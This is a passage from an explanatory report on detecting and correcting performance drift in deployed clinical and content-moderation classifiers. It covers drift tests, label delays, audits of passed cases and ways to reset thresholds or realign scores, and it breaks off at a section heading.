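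On 76,378 tweets from 2021 and 2022, the researchers' model flagged 663 and a commercial moderation tool flagged 678, with 598 in common. Many of the 65 tweets that only the researchers' model flagged contained newer insults, such as "karen". The commercial tool flagged 80 that their model missed, some because the insulting words were not on the list. Nobody had labeled the whole set, so we can't tell which system was more accurate.

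The method works best for words that are nearly always insults, so the researchers first removed highly context-dependent words from their starting list. One source list had included "India", for example, which would have led the method to propose the names of other countries. The method can also miss slurs that usually have a harmless meaning. If 99% of the uses of "snowflake" are about the weather, a method that gives each word a single vector will place it near "frost" and "ice" and never propose it as a slur.

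### Language models that can look a word up

A large language model's training data covers more words than an older classifier's, but it also stops at a certain date. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, studied Chinese terms that look innocent but have become toxic, such as "country girl", a label used to disparage feminists. When they gave language models access to current web pages about a term before asking for a judgment, even small models of about 3 billion parameters outperformed recent large ones.

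This suggests that the large models lacked information about current usage more than they lacked reasoning ability. Web search also offers a way to update a moderator without retraining it. But a search can help only after people have begun to explain or discuss the new meaning online, so both the model and the search may miss a term that is still used only by a small group.

*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested language models on Chinese online reviews in which customers used coded wording to hide complaints rather than hate speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught the most coded reviews but raised more false alarms. Qwen2.5-7B had the highest PPV, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance between catching coded reviews and avoiding false alarms. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. A platform that switched from Qwen to Gemini for this task would catch more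 coded posts but would have to recheck its thresholds, because a larger share of the flagged posts would be false alarms.

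## Detecting a shift before the outcomes are known

Operators can fully check a threshold only against labels, which arrive late. Sepsis labels take days, and a cancer that breast screening missed may not be found for two or three years. Until then, operators have to rely on signals that they can collect sooner but that are harder to interpret.

### Five signals in order of arrival

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
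|---|---|---|---|
| Input statistics | Before the model scores the case | New equipment, missing measurements, different patients or posts | Whether the change matters to the model |
| Score distribution | As soon as the model has scored enough cases | Scores rising or falling anywhere on the scale | Whether the cases changed or the scores went wrong |
| Alert rate | At the same time as the scores | A change in staff workload | Errors that cancel out |
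| Staff complaints | After days or weeks | Alerts that make no sense, including faults nobody thought to measure | Cases that never triggered an alert |
| Labels | After days, months or years | Sensitivity, PPV and calibration | The cause of a decline |

The alert rate is the easiest of these to track, and the recall rate revealed the unsuitable mammography thresholds in Aberdeen and London. But a steady alert rate is weak evidence that a system is still working well. If sensitivity on the invented ward of 1,000 patients fell from 0.80 to 0.60 while the false positive rate rose from 0.10 to 0.11, the ward would still get about 135 alerts, but the system would miss 20 ill patients instead of 10.

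The full distribution of scores can reveal a shift before the number of alerts changes. If most patients' scores rise from 0.02 to 0.06, a threshold of 0.10 produces no extra alerts, but another rise of the same size would produce many.

People can only complain about errors they notice. Nurses at Michigan reported the excess of sepsis alerts in 2020, but when a model misses a patient, nurses have no alert to complain about. Similarly, appeals against removed posts don't reveal harmful posts that were left up.

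Labels give the strongest evidence of a shift, but they are not conclusive. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that a fall in measured performance does not identify its cause, because every type of shift they describe can produce one. The labels may also be wrong. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the Sepsis-3 criteria they used do not fully agree with doctors' chart reviews.

An operator can sometimes detect a shift sooner by checking an outcome that is known earlier. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will survive 30 days. The hospital can track how well the same scores predict survival at 5 days and treat a decline as an early warning. This works only if the scores become less accurate for both outcomes together.

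### How a drift detector works

A drift detector tests whether a recent group of cases differs from a reference group by more than chance would produce, and it doesn't need labels to do so.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to check whether the distribution of a single variable, such as age or the triage score, has changed. If 70% of last year's scores were below 0.05 but only 58% of this month's are, the gap at 0.05 is 12 percentage points. The test finds the largest such gap at any point on the scale and calculates how often chance alone would produce one at least as large.

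An image contains too many numbers to compare directly, so a neural network first condenses it into a few hundred. A test called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) then measures how much more similar the condensed images are to others in their own group than to those in the other group. To judge the result, the software repeats the calculation many times, each time shuffling all the images into two random groups. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01.

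Statistical tests easily catch abrupt changes in the data. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The p-value was 0.41 without a shift and below 0.001 when the images came from a different manufacturer's machines. The model's AUROC also fell on those images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (2024) used control charts, which plot a daily figure and raise an alarm when it leaves its normal range. In simulations with 100 images a day, the charts detected children's X-rays among adult ones and a switch to another hospital's images.

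Frequent testing creates false alarms. With the usual cutoff of p < 0.05, a hospital that runs one independent test a month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year in which nothing changes.

### COVID-19 in Canadian chest X-rays

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, retrospectively tested three detectors on a real shift. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, covering January 2016 to December 2020, and a model that scores each X-ray for 14 findings.

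One detector compared the images, each condensed to 512 numbers. Another compared only the model's 14 scores, and a third combined the two. All three used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). To look for COVID-19, the researchers repeatedly compared 500 images from one 30-day period with 500 from a later period, with a 30-day gap between them.

The combined detector flagged the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, both with a delay. The model's AUROC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

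Some of the delay came from the pandemic itself. Fewer people were having X-rays, so the researchers sometimes had to extend a period until it contained 500 images. Another drawback of the moving reference period is that once both periods come after a lasting change, they look alike again and the alarm stops, even if nobody has corrected the threshold.

The simplest explanation for the flat AUROC is that the model went on ranking patients well, which would mean the detector had found a change that did not harm this model. Averaging can also hide a decline. When the researchers artificially increased the share of patients from one hospital site, the averaged measures changed by less than 3%, while the results for individual findings changed more. A flat AUROC also does not show whether a fixed threshold would have flagged far more patients during the first wave.

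The labels could also have hidden a change. Software had extracted them from the radiologists' reports, and a new disease can change how radiologists write. Kore and colleagues warn that automatic labels may drift along with the data they are used to check.

Labels that people assign by hand can also mislead if the sample stops matching the patients. In a simplified version of the researchers' example, a hospital checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women every month because that was once its mix of patients. If 10% of the alerts for men and 20% of the alerts for women are wrong, the sample gives an error rate of 11%. When women later make up 90% of the patients, the true rate is 19%, but the monthly check still gives 11%. A detector that compares inputs would show that the sample is out of date.

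The detectors also missed some large shifts. With 4,000 images in each group, the combined detector picked up a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30%. The researchers could not explain the difference, and they worry that such a tool would protect some groups of patients better than others.

Sample size mattered just as much. When the researchers added male patients, a test with 4,000 images reached significance at a 40% increase, while a test with 500 images never did. The Mississauga hospitals supplied about 130 usable X-rays a day, so collecting 4,000 took a month. A clinic with 20 a day would need more than six months.

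### When drift and accuracy moved together

*CHEXSTRAY* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) had reported a more encouraging result two years earlier. It combined three kinds of evidence into one daily figure: the data stored with each X-ray (such as the patient's age and the machine's settings), a condensed version of the image, and the model's scores. In a simulated stream of Spanish X-rays from 2014, this figure fell when the AUROC fell.

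One experiment simulated a failed filter that let side views of the chest through to a model trained only on frontal views. The model's AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 when side views joined the stream, and to about 0.75 when only side views remained. The combined figure fell to about −4 and then −8 at the same two points.

The shifts were much cruder than the arrival of COVID-19, and the researchers had designed them to worsen the model's performance. In another experiment, they replaced the normal stream with sick patients who had low scores and healthy patients who had high ones. This necessarily changes the distribution of scores, so a figure that includes the scores was almost certain to change too.

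The method also needed labels to set up. Soin and colleagues weighted each input based on how closely it had tracked the model's performance on labeled X-rays, some of them chosen because the model did badly on them. With equal weights, the combined figure separated mild from severe declines much less clearly. The method may therefore work best for the kinds of failure its developers have already seen.

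Their third experiment points towards the Canadian result. When they added children's X-rays, the combined figure fell steeply but the AUROC fell less, because pneumonia looks similar enough in children for the model to detect it.

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful* that a detector can raise an alarm even when a model's scores have not changed. The last layer of an image classifier turns a long list of internal numbers into a few scores, and many possible changes to that list have no effect on the scores. The researchers made only changes of that kind, and the scores stayed the same to 13 decimal places. A detector monitoring the internal numbers still raised an alarm in all six tests, while one monitoring the scores raised none.

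They also altered X-rays in 30 ways, such as by adding blur or noise or changing the brightness, and ran them through two models. The detector that monitored the internal numbers raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and the one that monitored the scores did so in 52%. But the size of the change in the average score was the best predictor of a worse Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The internal numbers were the better guide to losses in AUROC.

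In two more models, the researchers added a constant to the raw outputs, which raises every score without changing the order of the patients. The detector on the internal numbers missed this in all six tests, while the detector on the scores caught the four larger changes. This may be the study's most useful result for a hospital with a fixed threshold, because a general rise in scores doubled the alerts on the invented ward.

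The two original models had AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the researchers' own standard. The other two models performed better and showed the same contrast between the detectors. A sensible hospital would monitor both the images and the scores, checking the equipment after an image alarm and the threshold after a score alarm.

### Estimating accuracy from the scores

A detector shows that something has changed but not how many errors result. Some methods also estimate sensitivity or PPV from the scores alone.

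The simplest method treats the scores as accurate probabilities, as does the formula for wrongful removals in Muric and Minton's framework. Suppose a model flags 100 patients with an average score of 0.80 and passes 900 with an average score of 0.02. If the scores are calibrated, about 80 of the flagged patients and 18 of the others are ill. The estimated PPV is 80%, and the estimated sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 18), or 82%.

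The sensitivity estimate depends on the model being calibrated. If 4% of the patients the model passed are ill, it has missed 36 people and its sensitivity is 69%, but the estimate is still 82% because its inputs have not changed.

*Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tests this method against alternatives that correct for some miscalibration. One of these, average threshold confidence, starts with labeled cases. If the model was right on 90% of them, the software finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed, say 0.70. If only 83% of new cases exceed 0.70, the estimated accuracy is 83%. The paper extends average threshold confidence by applying it separately to flagged and passed cases, which yields estimates of PPV, sensitivity and other metrics. The technique assumes that the link between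 confidence and correctness in the labeled cases still holds in the new ones.

Researchers trained models for three conditions on each of three large collections of chest X-rays, then tried to predict how each model would do on the other two collections. On average, the methods misjudged accuracy by less than one percentage point on new images from a model's own collection and by about five points on images from elsewhere. The face-value method did far worse on positive predictive value, probably because the scores were badly calibrated. The extended threshold method was the most reliable overall.

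The researchers then created shifts on purpose. In one, they added white bars to the sides of X-rays, mostly those of patients with fluid around the lungs, so that the model learned to associate the bars with the disease. When they later broke this association, the model's estimated performance fell, but by less than its actual performance, because the model was confidently wrong about some of the new images. This is the weakness of confidence scores on unfamiliar input.

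None of the methods estimated both sensitivity and PPV well when only the prevalence changed. Some did reasonably well on sensitivity, and others were better on PPV. In the original X-rays, 38% of patients had the condition, and the researchers varied this from 5% to 95%. Bayes' rule explains the difficulty. Suppose a score of 0.80 means an 80% risk when the prevalence is 38%. If the prevalence drops to 5% and the images of ill and healthy patients look the same as before, the model still gives the same X-ray a score of 0.80, but the true risk is now about 26%. A method that treats the score as the true risk would overestimate the PPV threefold.

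Prevalence changes constantly in hospitals and on platforms. Flühmann and colleagues recommend combining performance estimates with a test that identifies the type of shift.

### More disease or different images

In 2025, *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, presented such a test, designed to distinguish a change in prevalence from a change in the images without any new labels. This is hard to do from the scores alone, because a scanner that produces brighter images and a sicker group of patients can both raise them.

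The method first checks for any shift, using one test on the scores and another on condensed images. If it finds one, it continues in four steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence in the new cases from the model's scores.
2. Draw a new sample from the labeled reference cases so that it has the estimated prevalence.
3. Compare the condensed images again. If the difference has disappeared, only the prevalence changed.
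4. If the difference remains, the images have changed. Compare the scores again: if a difference in scores has now disappeared, the prevalence changed as well.

If 4% of patients in the reference set have pneumonia and the software estimates 20% for a new month, it draws a reference sample with 20% pneumonia and repeats the comparison. The two sets should now look alike if the only change was more pneumonia. If a new scanner had inflated the scores, the 20% estimate would be wrong, but the images would still differ after the adjustment, and the method would report a change in the images.

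Roschewitz and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating shifts by changing the mix of patients, machines or sites. With 500 images, or 250 mammography exams, the method correctly identified 91% of the changes in prevalence and 87% of the changes in images. It was less reliable when both happened at once, and was right 75% of the time for combined changes in prevalence and in the proportion of women. The 75% figure may be more relevant to a pandemic, which changes many things at once.

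The right remedy depends on what has changed. If only the prevalence has changed, a simple formula can correct every score, but if the images have changed, engineers may need to make the new images resemble the old ones or retrain the model.

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can make the errors worse. Suppose a scanner upgrade inflates the scores, and staff conclude that the disease's prevalence has risen from 10% to 20%. The standard correction for that rise multiplies each patient's odds of disease by 2.25. A score of 0.10, which the upgrade had already pushed too high, becomes 0.20, and the correction adds more false alarms to those the upgrade caused.

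The method can't distinguish a new scanner from a change in the patients' age or sex, since both alter the images. Records of machines, software versions and patients can help tell the two apart, as the image headers did in Aberdeen.

### Alerts that change their own labels

Even labels that are complete and arrive on time can be misleading once a model is in use. If an alert prompts a treatment that works, the patient never has the predicted outcome, and the alert is recorded as a false alarm. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatment a confounding medical intervention.

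Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 10 of the 900 it did not flag, so its true PPV is 40% and its sensitivity is 80%. Doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent half of the 40 from deteriorating. The record now contains 20 correct alerts and 10 misses, which gives a PPV of 20% and a sensitivity of 67%. More effective treatment would lower both figures further, and a hospital that took them literally might switch off a model that was helping patients.

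In the researchers' simulations, when alerts raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and measured PPV about 65% below, so a true PPV of 40% would have been measured as 14%. Results for patients without an alert are unaffected, as long as the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

Sepsis alerts can also inflate the measured PPV, because an alert may prompt the culture and antibiotics that some definitions of sepsis require. Suppose 15 of 100 flagged patients have sepsis. If the alerts lead doctors to treat another 10 whose abnormal readings have a different cause, the hospital may record 25 cases and a PPV of 25%. Early antibiotics may also lower the count by preventing organ failure in some of the real cases, but a hospital can't assume that the two effects cancel out.

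The cleanest way to test a model already in use is to hide its alerts for a random group of patients and measure its performance on them. Ansari and colleagues consider this ethically difficult once doctors rely on the alerts. In silent testing before launch, nobody acts on the scores, so they can't affect outcomes, but this testing can't reveal a later decline. Overall patient outcomes aren't a clean test of the model, because they can stay flat when doctors ignore a good model.

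They propose to estimate how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented and add them back:

true PPV = observed PPV + (outcomes prevented per patient / share of patients flagged)

In the invented example, the alerts prevented 20 bad outcomes among 1,000 patients, or 0.02 per patient, and the model flagged 10% of patients. The corrected PPV is 0.20 + (0.02 / 0.10), or 40%, which is the true value.

The hard part is estimating the 0.02, which depends on how many more patients got treatment because of the model and how much the treatment helped them. Doctors treat sicker patients more often, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients would give the wrong answer. The method needs data on everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome, and no test can confirm that the data are complete. The method worked well in simulations, where the researchers knew the correct answer.

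The correction also handles only one prediction per patient or stay. Epic's sepsis model scores each patient many times, so a hospital would have to simplify the data considerably to use the correction with it.

### Auditing the cases that the model passed

To find out how many cases a model misses, people have to check a random sample of those it passed, as Pinterest's auditors do. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) similarly recommends that, when hospitals use one AI system to check another's output, reviewers sample what the checker rejects as well as what it accepts. Rechecking a fixed set of old cases can show whether the checker has changed, but not whether it is still reliable on today's patients.

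Random audits are expensive because misses are rare. Let m be the share of passed cases that are misses. The chance that n random cases contain no miss is (1 − m)^n. To find the largest m that is still plausible, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − m)^n = 0.05, so m ≈ 3 / n

If reviewers check n passed cases and find no misses, they can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Checking 300 cases without finding a miss therefore puts the rate below about 1 in 100. To rule out 1 in 1,000, reviewers need about 3,000 cases without a miss, which takes 100 hours at two minutes each. If they find one miss, they need about 4,700 cases to support the same claim. If they recognize only 80% of misses, they need about 3,750 cases with none found.

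A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 can still mean many missed cases. In Aberdeen, routine screening found about 80 cancers per 10,000 women, and Mia's adjusted thresholds passed about 8,700 of every 10,000. One miss per 1,000 passed women would mean almost 9 missed cancers, or about one for every nine that routine screening found. The invented platform leaves 96,000 low-scoring posts up each day, so the same rate would mean 96 harmful posts a day.

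Audits are also slow. A team that reviews 100 passed cases a week needs 30 weeks to reach 3,000, and its result is an average over those 30 weeks. If the miss rate jumped from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the team would have a 13% chance of finding no misses in the next four weeks.

Reviewers can find more misses per hour by concentrating on scores just below the threshold, but they must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Some of the sample also has to come from the lowest scores, because a post with a slur unfamiliar to the model may score close to zero. Drift detectors can help staff decide when a larger audit is worth the money.

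### How many hospitals check

Many American hospitals have not tested their predictive models on their own patients. In a 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Nong and colleagues analyzed a national hospital survey. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers: Hospitals Need to Improve Accuracy, Bias Measurement in AI* reports that 61% of those hospitals had evaluated the models' accuracy on data from their own health system and 44% had checked them for bias. About 40% of all hospitals therefore both used a model and had tested its accuracy locally.

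The figures improved in the 2024 round of the survey, when 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. Among those hospitals, 71% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 57% had done so for bias, while 58% said they evaluated or monitored most or all of their models after launch.

The hospitals reported these answers themselves, and only about half of those invited took part. A "yes" could mean weekly monitoring of scores and alerts or a single spreadsheet compiled a year after launch. Of the two, only weekly monitoring would have caught a change like the Aberdeen software upgrade in time.

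Wealthier hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them. Small hospitals also see fewer patients, so even with more money they would need longer to collect the thousands of cases that a drift test or an audit requires.

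## How thresholds were reset

When staff notice that a system is producing too many alerts, the obvious response is to raise the threshold, which may take only a few minutes. Whether that is a good idea depends on why the number of alerts rose.

### The same 170 alerts for two reasons

The invented ward has 1,000 patients, 50 of them ill, and gets 135 alerts. Suppose the number of ill patients doubles to 100 while the model and threshold stay the same. The ward now gets 170 alerts, with a PPV of 47%.

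Suppose instead that 50 patients are ill, as before, but a software change has raised everyone's score by about 0.18 standard deviations, less than a third of the drift in the earlier example. This also produces 170 alerts, but their PPV is only 25%.

A manager who counts alerts sees the same increase in both cases and can bring the count back to 135 by raising the threshold. The table shows the results, again assuming that the scores of ill and well patients follow bell curves of equal width.

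| Situation | Alerts | Ill patients flagged | False alarms | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness doubled, old threshold | 170 | 80 | 90 | 20 |
| Illness doubled, higher threshold | 135 | 74 | 61 | 26 |
| Scores drifted up, old threshold | 170 | 42 | 128 | 8 |
| Scores drifted up, higher threshold | 135 | 40 | 95 | 10 |

Raising the threshold after the drift is right because it restores exactly the balance the hospital originally chose. But if illness has doubled instead, raising the threshold leaves six additional ill patients without an alert.

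The hospital might even have a reason to lower the threshold. In this example, a patient scoring exactly at the old threshold had an 8% chance of being ill before the increase and has a 15% chance after it. If 8% was enough to justify an alert, the hospital should now also alert on somewhat lower scores, which would mean about 247 alerts. It may have too few nurses to handle that many and have to raise the threshold anyway, but this would ration the nurses' time without correcting the scores.

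A short chart review can often show whether illness has doubled or the scores have drifted, although for sepsis the answer takes days. Of 50 randomly chosen alerts, about 24 would be correct if illness had doubled and about 12 if the scores had drifted.

### Seven remedies

Moving a single threshold is only one option. The times below are rough and assume a busy hospital or screening service.

| Remedy | Data needed | Time needed | Main risk |
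|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the system | None | None | Correct alerts stop too |
| Match a target workload | Alert counts | Days to weeks | More missed cases if illness has increased |
| Match a target sensitivity | Many labeled true cases | Weeks to years | A large rise in false alarms |
| Set thresholds per site or software version | Equipment records and enough cases for each group | Weeks to months | Unreliable thresholds for small groups |
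| Realign the scores | A few hundred unlabeled cases per machine, plus old scores | Days to weeks | A real rise in illness disappears from the scores |
| Retrain locally | Many labeled local cases | Months | Errors in local labels enter the model |
| Silence repeat alerts | The time of each patient's last alert | None | No new alert if a patient gets worse |

Pausing alerts is the easiest option to carry out. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 without first having to establish why they had increased. On the invented ward, a pause would stop all 170 alerts, 80 of which would be correct if illness had doubled. The software can keep scoring patients during the pause without sending alerts, which gives the hospital some basis for deciding when to resume.

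Pausing alerts is harder once staff rely on them. Wong and colleagues thought the ideal way to test Epic's two sepsis models would have been to run both without alerting staff, but the four health systems depended on the models for patient care.

### Matching a target workload

Kelly and colleagues used two limits when they reset the threshold of Google's mammography model in London. The model's recall rate should be at most 2 percentage points higher than the first human reader's. The predicted share of cases going to arbitration, where the service settles disagreements between readers, should stay below 2.5 times its level with human readers alone.

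The first period included 3,678 screens, enough to measure a recall rate of about 12% to within roughly one percentage point. Tying the target to the human readers' recall rate is also safer than fixing the number of alerts, because readers would probably recall more women if more women had cancer.

After the reset, the model's recall rate equaled the first limit at one service and was well above it at the other. First readers at the second service had begun to recall fewer women, which lowered the target. Cancer was also more common among the women screened after the reset, which would have raised the model's rate slightly.

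The breast screening program in the Capital Region of Denmark moved a threshold for a different purpose. Its main goal in using AI was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable, according to the program's head, Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*. The commercial tool Transpara scores each examination up to 10. From November 2021, one radiologist instead of two read the examinations that scored 5 or lower. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, reports that the program raised this cutoff to 7 on 3 May 2022. As a result, more women had only one human reader.

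Most of the figures for the two periods come from Hall (2024), *Use of Mammography AI Leads to 12 Percent CDR Increase*. The share of women in whom screening found cancer is the recall rate minus the share with false positives.

| | Cutoff of 5 | Cutoff of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2.69% | 2.26% |
| False positives, as a share of women screened | 1.82% | 1.47% |
| Women with cancer found (calculated) | 0.87% | 0.79% |
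| Invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes | 85.5% | 70.2% |

Recalls fell, and a larger share of them led to a cancer diagnosis. But the program found about 8 fewer cancers per 10,000 women. If each period covered about half of the 58,246 women in the study, chance could easily have produced a difference of that size, so these figures neither show nor rule out that the higher cutoff caused radiologists to miss cancers.

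The study's main result is a rise in the share of women found to have cancer, from 0.70% in the year before AI to 0.82% in the whole period after it. Because the comparison covers that whole period, it can't isolate the effect of the new cutoff. The median gap between screenings had also grown from 845 to 993 days, which gave cancers more time to become visible.

The last row of the table shows a fall in the share of cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, a possible concern because cancer that has spread there is more advanced. Lauritzen and colleagues suggest that the fall may reflect small numbers and large monthly variation. The cutoff is unlikely to be the main cause. Even if none of the cancers no longer found had spread, losing them would have lowered the share only from 85.5% to about 84%.

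Cancers that screening missed would be better evidence, but they take years to appear. RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload* says the study's minimum follow-up of 180 days was too short to assess them. In February 2026, almost four years after the program raised the cutoff, Vejborg still listed data on interval cancers as the next step.

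The program's results give some evidence of what the remaining reader contributes. By the end of 2022, the program had used single reading for 53,438 low-risk examinations. Radiologists recalled 215 women after these examinations and found 14 cancers. All 14 were new or had changed since the previous examination, and the AI had no earlier images to compare. A second radiologist might have found more, but these figures can't show how many.

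The number of cases people review is also an incomplete measure of workload. Vejborg equates one diagnostic examination after a recall with 30 to 50 single readings. At that rate, the fall in recalls saved as much work as 130 to 215 readings per 1,000 women, in addition to the second readings that the higher cutoff removed.

### Matching a target sensitivity

A hospital can instead choose the share of true cases it wants to catch (the sensitivity) and accept the resulting workload. On the invented ward, this method sets the threshold correctly in both situations. When illness doubles, sensitivity is still 80%, so the threshold stays the same and alerts rise to 170. When the scores drift up, sensitivity rises to about 85%, and raising the threshold to restore 80% brings alerts back to 135.

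Measuring sensitivity requires labeled true cases, and cancer screening produces few of them. At the average cancer rate in the London test, the 3,678 screens before the reset would have contained about 29 cancers. With so few, an estimated sensitivity of 80% could be wrong by about 15 percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to 5 points would take about 250 cancers, which means screening more than 30,000 women. This is more practical for sepsis, since a hospital where 5% of patients develop it would need about 5,000 patients for the same precision.

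Setting a threshold to keep sensitivity fixed can also raise false alarms. Before the Danish program went live, its researchers simulated screening by AI alone on 114,421 past examinations, with the threshold set to match the radiologists' sensitivity. Vejborg reports that false positives rose from 2,107 to 5,825. The program kept at least one radiologist for every examination.

### Separate thresholds and realigned scores

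When only some of the machines have changed, a single new threshold will be wrong for the others. The Aberdeen service therefore needed one threshold for each software version. Separate thresholds require reliable records of which machine and software produced each image. They also divide the available cases into smaller groups, and the next upgrade may create another group with no cases.

Researchers at Kheiron, which made the AI tool used in Aberdeen, and at Imperial College London developed a method that leaves the threshold alone and converts the scores instead. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, call it unsupervised prediction alignment. It has three steps:

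1. Take the model's scores for a reference set of images from the old scanner and calculate the share that falls below each score. Do the same for a recent set from the new scanner.
2. Match scores that have the same share below them, and join the matched points with straight lines.
3. Use these lines to convert every later score from the new scanner, then compare the result with the old threshold.

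Scores from the new scanner can be converted to the old scanner's scale by matching percentiles, without knowing which women have cancer. Suppose 90% of the old scanner's images score below 0.30 and 95% below 0.40, while for the new scanner those scores are 0.50 and 0.60. A new score of 0.50 then becomes 0.30, and 0.60 becomes 0.40. A score of 0.55 is halfway between 0.50 and 0.60, so it becomes 0.35. With a recall threshold of 0.40, the original score would lead to a recall, but the converted score would not.

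The researchers tested the method on past mammograms. They used images from Hologic machines in Britain as the reference and set the threshold where sensitivity equaled specificity (the share of healthy cases not flagged). They then applied the model to images from three other manufacturers' machines. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

| Machine | Country | Index before alignment | Index after alignment |
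|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Siemens | Britain | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GE | Britain | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The improvement on the IMS Giotto images was very large. On the other two, the index hardly changed, but the method still largely restored the intended balance between the two kinds of error. An index of 0.60 can mean a sensitivity of 95% with a specificity of 65%, or 80% for both, and these are very different screening programs. Results were similar on tissue images from two hospitals that used different stains.

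Alignment has an advantage over moving the threshold because it corrects the whole scale. A system with a review band has two thresholds, and alignment corrects the scores around both at once. Before alignment, the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.13 on the reference images and 0.29 on the new ones. Alignment reduced the gap on the new images to 0.14. This is no better than the reference because the method copies the old scale, including its errors.

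The correction also needs little data. About 250 mammography cases from the new scanner were enough to correct the balance, and 500 gave nearly the best possible results. Roschewitz and colleagues estimate that many screening sites could collect 500 in days. The Aberdeen service would need about ten days across all its machines at its 2016 to 2019 screening rate. But each machine requires its own correction, so if five machines shared the work equally, each would need about seven weeks to reach 500.

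The researchers also simulated a software update that made images sharper. Each week's correction used cases from the previous two weeks, and the scores adapted quickly. However, the first week after an update would still get the old correction, and the second would get one based on both old and new images. A service that knows the date of an upgrade can check the cases from those two weeks by hand.

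### Why alignment needs a stable case mix

Alignment makes the new scores follow the old distribution, so roughly the same share of cases is above the threshold as before. This is correct if only the scanner has changed. On the ward where illness has doubled, alignment would lower everyone's score until about 135 patients were again above the threshold. The ward would miss 26 ill patients, just as it would if a manager had raised the threshold to reduce the workload.

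If the hospital knows that the rate of illness has doubled, it can avoid this by drawing a reference sample in which 10% of the patients are ill. In that sample, 17% score above the threshold, so alignment gives 170 alerts.

Assuming a stable case mix is much safer in breast screening than in a hospital during an epidemic. Screening finds cancer in fewer than 1% of women, so even if that rate doubled, the recall rate would rise by less than one percentage point. In the researchers' tests, 2.5% of the reference images and 1.8% to 1.9% of the others showed cancer, a difference too small to test the method much. If Michigan had aligned its April 2020 sepsis scores with those from before the pandemic, the share of patients triggering alerts would have returned to about its old level, however sick the patients were.

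Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic alignment when the cause of a shift is unclear. They suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so that people can check whether the patients have changed too. A later test by Roschewitz and colleagues (2025) for distinguishing a rise in disease from a change in the images could help with this check.

### Retraining and silencing

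Neither a new threshold nor alignment can repair a model that has become worse at ranking patients. Alignment keeps the cases in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. Kelly and colleagues expect a threshold change to be enough for moderate drift, but think substantial changes in imaging may require retraining.

Hospitals still have to choose a threshold after retraining a model on local data. The four health systems that retrained Epic's version 2 needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of sepsis cases. A retrained model produces new scores, so a hospital that keeps its old threshold may change its alert rate without intending to.

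After an alert, silencing stops the software from sending more for the same patient for a set time, but leaves the scores and the threshold unchanged. Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence at the four health systems. It substantially reduced the number of sepsis alerts, but PPV remained low, so staff would still have had to assess many alerts for each true case.

Silencing repeat alerts can reduce their number without increasing the share that are correct. Epic's software scores each patient every 15 minutes, so in an extreme case, a patient who stays above the threshold for a day could trigger 96 alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours after each one would reduce that to three. If ten patients stayed above the threshold all day and one had sepsis, the total would fall from 960 alerts to 30, but one in ten would still be correct.

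Silencing alerts can also hide a change in a patient's score. If the score rises from just above the threshold to a very high value two hours after the first alert, staff get no new alert for another six hours. A hospital could let a large rise trigger an alert during that period, though this would add some extra alerts.

Wong and colleagues also found that most alerts come soon after patients arrive, and silencing can't remove anyone's first alert. They suggest a team discussion or a quick check by a bedside nurse to sort the true alerts from the false ones. A hospital could also use the alert for something less urgent, such as adding the patient to a watchlist. Staff would have to assess 4 to 8 alerts to find one case of sepsis that occurs at any later point in the stay, far fewer than to find one that occurs within the next 12 hours.

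### Who may change a threshold

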